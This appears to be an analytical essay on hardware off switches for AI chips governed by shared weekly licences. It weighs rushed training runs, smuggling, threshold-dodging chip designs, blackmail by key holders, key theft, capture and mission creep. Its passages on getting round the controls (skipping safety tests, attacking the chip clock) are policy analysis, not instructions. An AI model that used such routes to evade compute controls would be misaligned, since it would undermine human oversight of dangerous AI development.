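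Hurrying to finish a training run is harder to prevent. Suppose a company is a third of the way through a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 H100s, with 19 days left, when it hears that the key holders may refuse their next signatures. If it moves another 200,000 chips from serving customers to training, the run would finish in just over six days, and the last licence might still be valid for seven. Engineers would lose time adding that many chips to a run, and the result might be worse. But the company would be tempted to skip its safety tests just when the key holders had found signs of danger.

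The key holders could reduce the temptation by deciding quickly and saying little beforehand, but governments that distrust them will want long, public debate. Permanent supervision of large runs, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would be better because inspectors who already know about a run could freeze it while the key holders deliberate.

A shared switch would change smuggling more than hoarding. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. If one state held the switch and could disable particular chips, the buyer of a smuggled chip would want the component removed. Under Buterin's scheme, the buyer could download the same weekly licence as everyone else, so a smuggled chip would stop working only when legal ones did. The valuable contraband would be old chips and any new ones made without the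 component, which might sell for more than faster chips that had it.

The law also has to define an AI chip, and designers will build chips that fall just outside the definition. Nvidia, for example, made the H20 to comply with export rules that limited chip performance. If a treaty covered only chips above a tenth of an H100's power, a company could buy a million chips just below that line and have nearly as much total compute as 100,000 H100s. Connecting them would be awkward and expensive, but Ansari cites research suggesting that large training runs can now work with about a hundredth as much bandwidth between machines, so it may be getting easier.

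MIRI avoids part of this problem by counting groups of chips, so that many small chips together fall under the same rules as a few large ones. Inspectors can apply that rule, but a factory can't, because it has to fit the off switch before anybody knows whether a chip will end up in a games console or a data centre. Governments would have to either put switches into ordinary computers or rely on inspectors to find big clusters of ordinary parts. The second option is closer to what Buterin wants.

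### Blackmail at the centre

A key holder could also use a switch for its own purposes, as the United States has done with export permission. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China in exchange for a 25% fee paid to the US government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Fortune had suggested before he took office that he might use chip licences as bargaining points in unrelated talks with other countries. An export licence affects only future chips, while a weekly licence affects the chips that a country's companies already use.

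If AI chips rent for $2.50 an hour, a week's use of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents (as of May 2026) is worth $8.4 billion. A key holder that could stop them all might ask for a large part of that in return for signing, or for a committee seat or an end to some sanctions. A sudden stop would do far more damage than the lost rent, so the key holder could demand far more than that rent.

Under a shared licence, the blackmailer's own country also suffers, but its loss depends on its share of the world's compute. The United States, with 72%, would lose about $6 billion of rental value in a week, while a country with 1% would lose $84 million. The holders with the least to lose from a stop would therefore be the most dangerous blackmailers. This is a problem because they are also the ones most likely to be outside the AI race and willing to stop the chips in a real emergency.

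If the rule required four of five signatures, no single body could carry out this threat, because the other four could keep the chips running while they dealt with the fifth. Two bodies could still do it together. They would have the most leverage during a long pause, when they could demand concessions before letting the chips restart. Public signing would at least reveal who had refused. Removing them would be hard, because any rule that stops rivals from replacing an honest key holder would also protect a blackmailer.

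Forging a licence would be harder than stopping the world's chips. Suppose an attacker targets every key holder in the same week, with independent 2% chances of stealing each key and of disabling each signing office. If a licence needs all three signatures, the attacker has about a one in 125,000 chance of stealing enough keys to forge one, but a 5.9% chance of stopping the chips. Requiring four of five signatures would reduce these chances to roughly one in 1.3 million and 0.4%. The offices shouldn't share signing software, because a single flaw in it could raise both chances enormously.

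A successful theft would also be difficult to undo. The key holders could switch to new keys, but notice of new keys would reach a chip only through its owner. An owner with the stolen keys could withhold that notice and keep issuing forged licences to its own chips. Giving each key a fixed expiry date, perhaps a year after it came into use, would limit how long this worked, but the key holders would then have to replace the keys every year without a mistake.

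A state might instead take over a key holder by choosing its director or paying most of its budget. If it captured one of the three key holders, it could cause a stop but couldn't license anything. Even if it captured all three, it couldn't keep its own chips running while everyone else's stopped, or turn off only the chips of a newspaper or political opponent. This inability to choose targets is the best protection in Buterin's scheme. Ansari lists abuse by authoritarian governments, suppression of academic research and capture by the leading AI firms among the dangers of central control over compute, and each is much easier when the controller can choose its target.

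Capture could still happen through the definition of a covered chip. A large AI company might lobby to require the component in the cheap chips its smaller competitors use, or to exempt its own new design. Even honest key holders would then be signing under a rule skewed in that company's favor. Manufacturers and large buyers should therefore have little say over the definition, even though they understand it best.

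### A temporary scheme that stays

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency. Citizens might accept a switch during two years of dangerous AI research and find twenty years later that international bodies still decide every week whether computers may run. The Chip Security Act, as PolicyRisk describes it, shows how a mandate can grow. It starts with location checks, then orders a study of further controls, then has the Commerce Secretary review them every year for three years to decide on additions or replacements. Supporters may have good reasons for each step, but the procedure makes adding a control easier than passing a new law.

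Buterin's reply, that weekly renewal is too annoying to spread to consumer devices, is one of his weaker arguments. A laptop that is online most days could fetch the renewal file of a few kilobytes automatically, and its owner would probably never notice. Only people who spent weeks offline would be annoyed, and they may be too few to block the expansion politically. If laptops do trail supercomputers by about five years, the pressure to cover them will also grow as the scheme gets older.

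An end date would be stronger protection. The component could stop requiring licences after, say, 31 December 2035, with the date fixed in its circuits. No committee could then extend its power over chips already sold. A government that wanted to continue could put a later date into new chips, which at recent growth rates would supply most of the world's compute within two years. Governments could therefore still extend the controls, but they would have to agree to do so openly and wait for the extension to take effect. The end date would also give owners a new reason to attack the chip's clock, since moving it past that date would permanently end the licence requirement.

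### One holder or several

A shared switch removes the fear that a rival will turn off a country's chips while keeping its own running, but there is still an advantage in owning the only chips that run. To compare the two motives, suppose a country that imports its AI chips could build its own supply at an extra cost of 2 units a year, because its factories are less efficient. If a stop disabled its imported chips, it would lose the equivalent of 30 units.

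If a rival alone holds the switch and has a 10% chance of using it against the country in any year, the expected loss is 3 a year, so the country should pay the 2 and build its own supply. If several bodies share the switch and the chance of a stop is 2% a year, the expected loss falls to 0.6, and an independent supply is no longer worth the cost as insurance. The chance is lower partly because a rival that wanted to stop this country's chips would have to stop its own as well.

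But an independent supply also lets the country gain ground on everyone else during a stop, because their chips are off. If it values that gain at 100, in addition to avoiding the loss of 30, its own supply is worth 0.02 × (30 + 100), or 2.6 a year, and it should build after all. In this example, building is worthwhile only if the country values the gain at more than 70. A single holder's switch offers no such gain, because the holder's own chips stay on.

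Frequent accidental shutdowns would also reduce the benefit of sharing. If the chips stopped by accident in 14% of years and the country lost 10 each time, its expected loss would rise from 0.6 to 2.0, just enough to justify a separate supply even if it had no interest in getting ahead. A reliable switch is therefore much less likely to provoke resistance than one that keeps failing.

How much a government expects to gain by carrying on alone during a stop depends on why it thinks the stop was called. If the key holders stop the chips only when near-superintelligent AI has begun to do dangerous things, a country that carries on runs the same risk in its own laboratories. A government that believes this may expect little gain, or even a loss. One that thinks the warning is exaggerated, or a trick by its rivals, will see the stop as two years without competition. To deter it, the other states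 would have to convince it that they would find its chips that lack the off switch and shut them down within weeks, by cutting the power if necessary.
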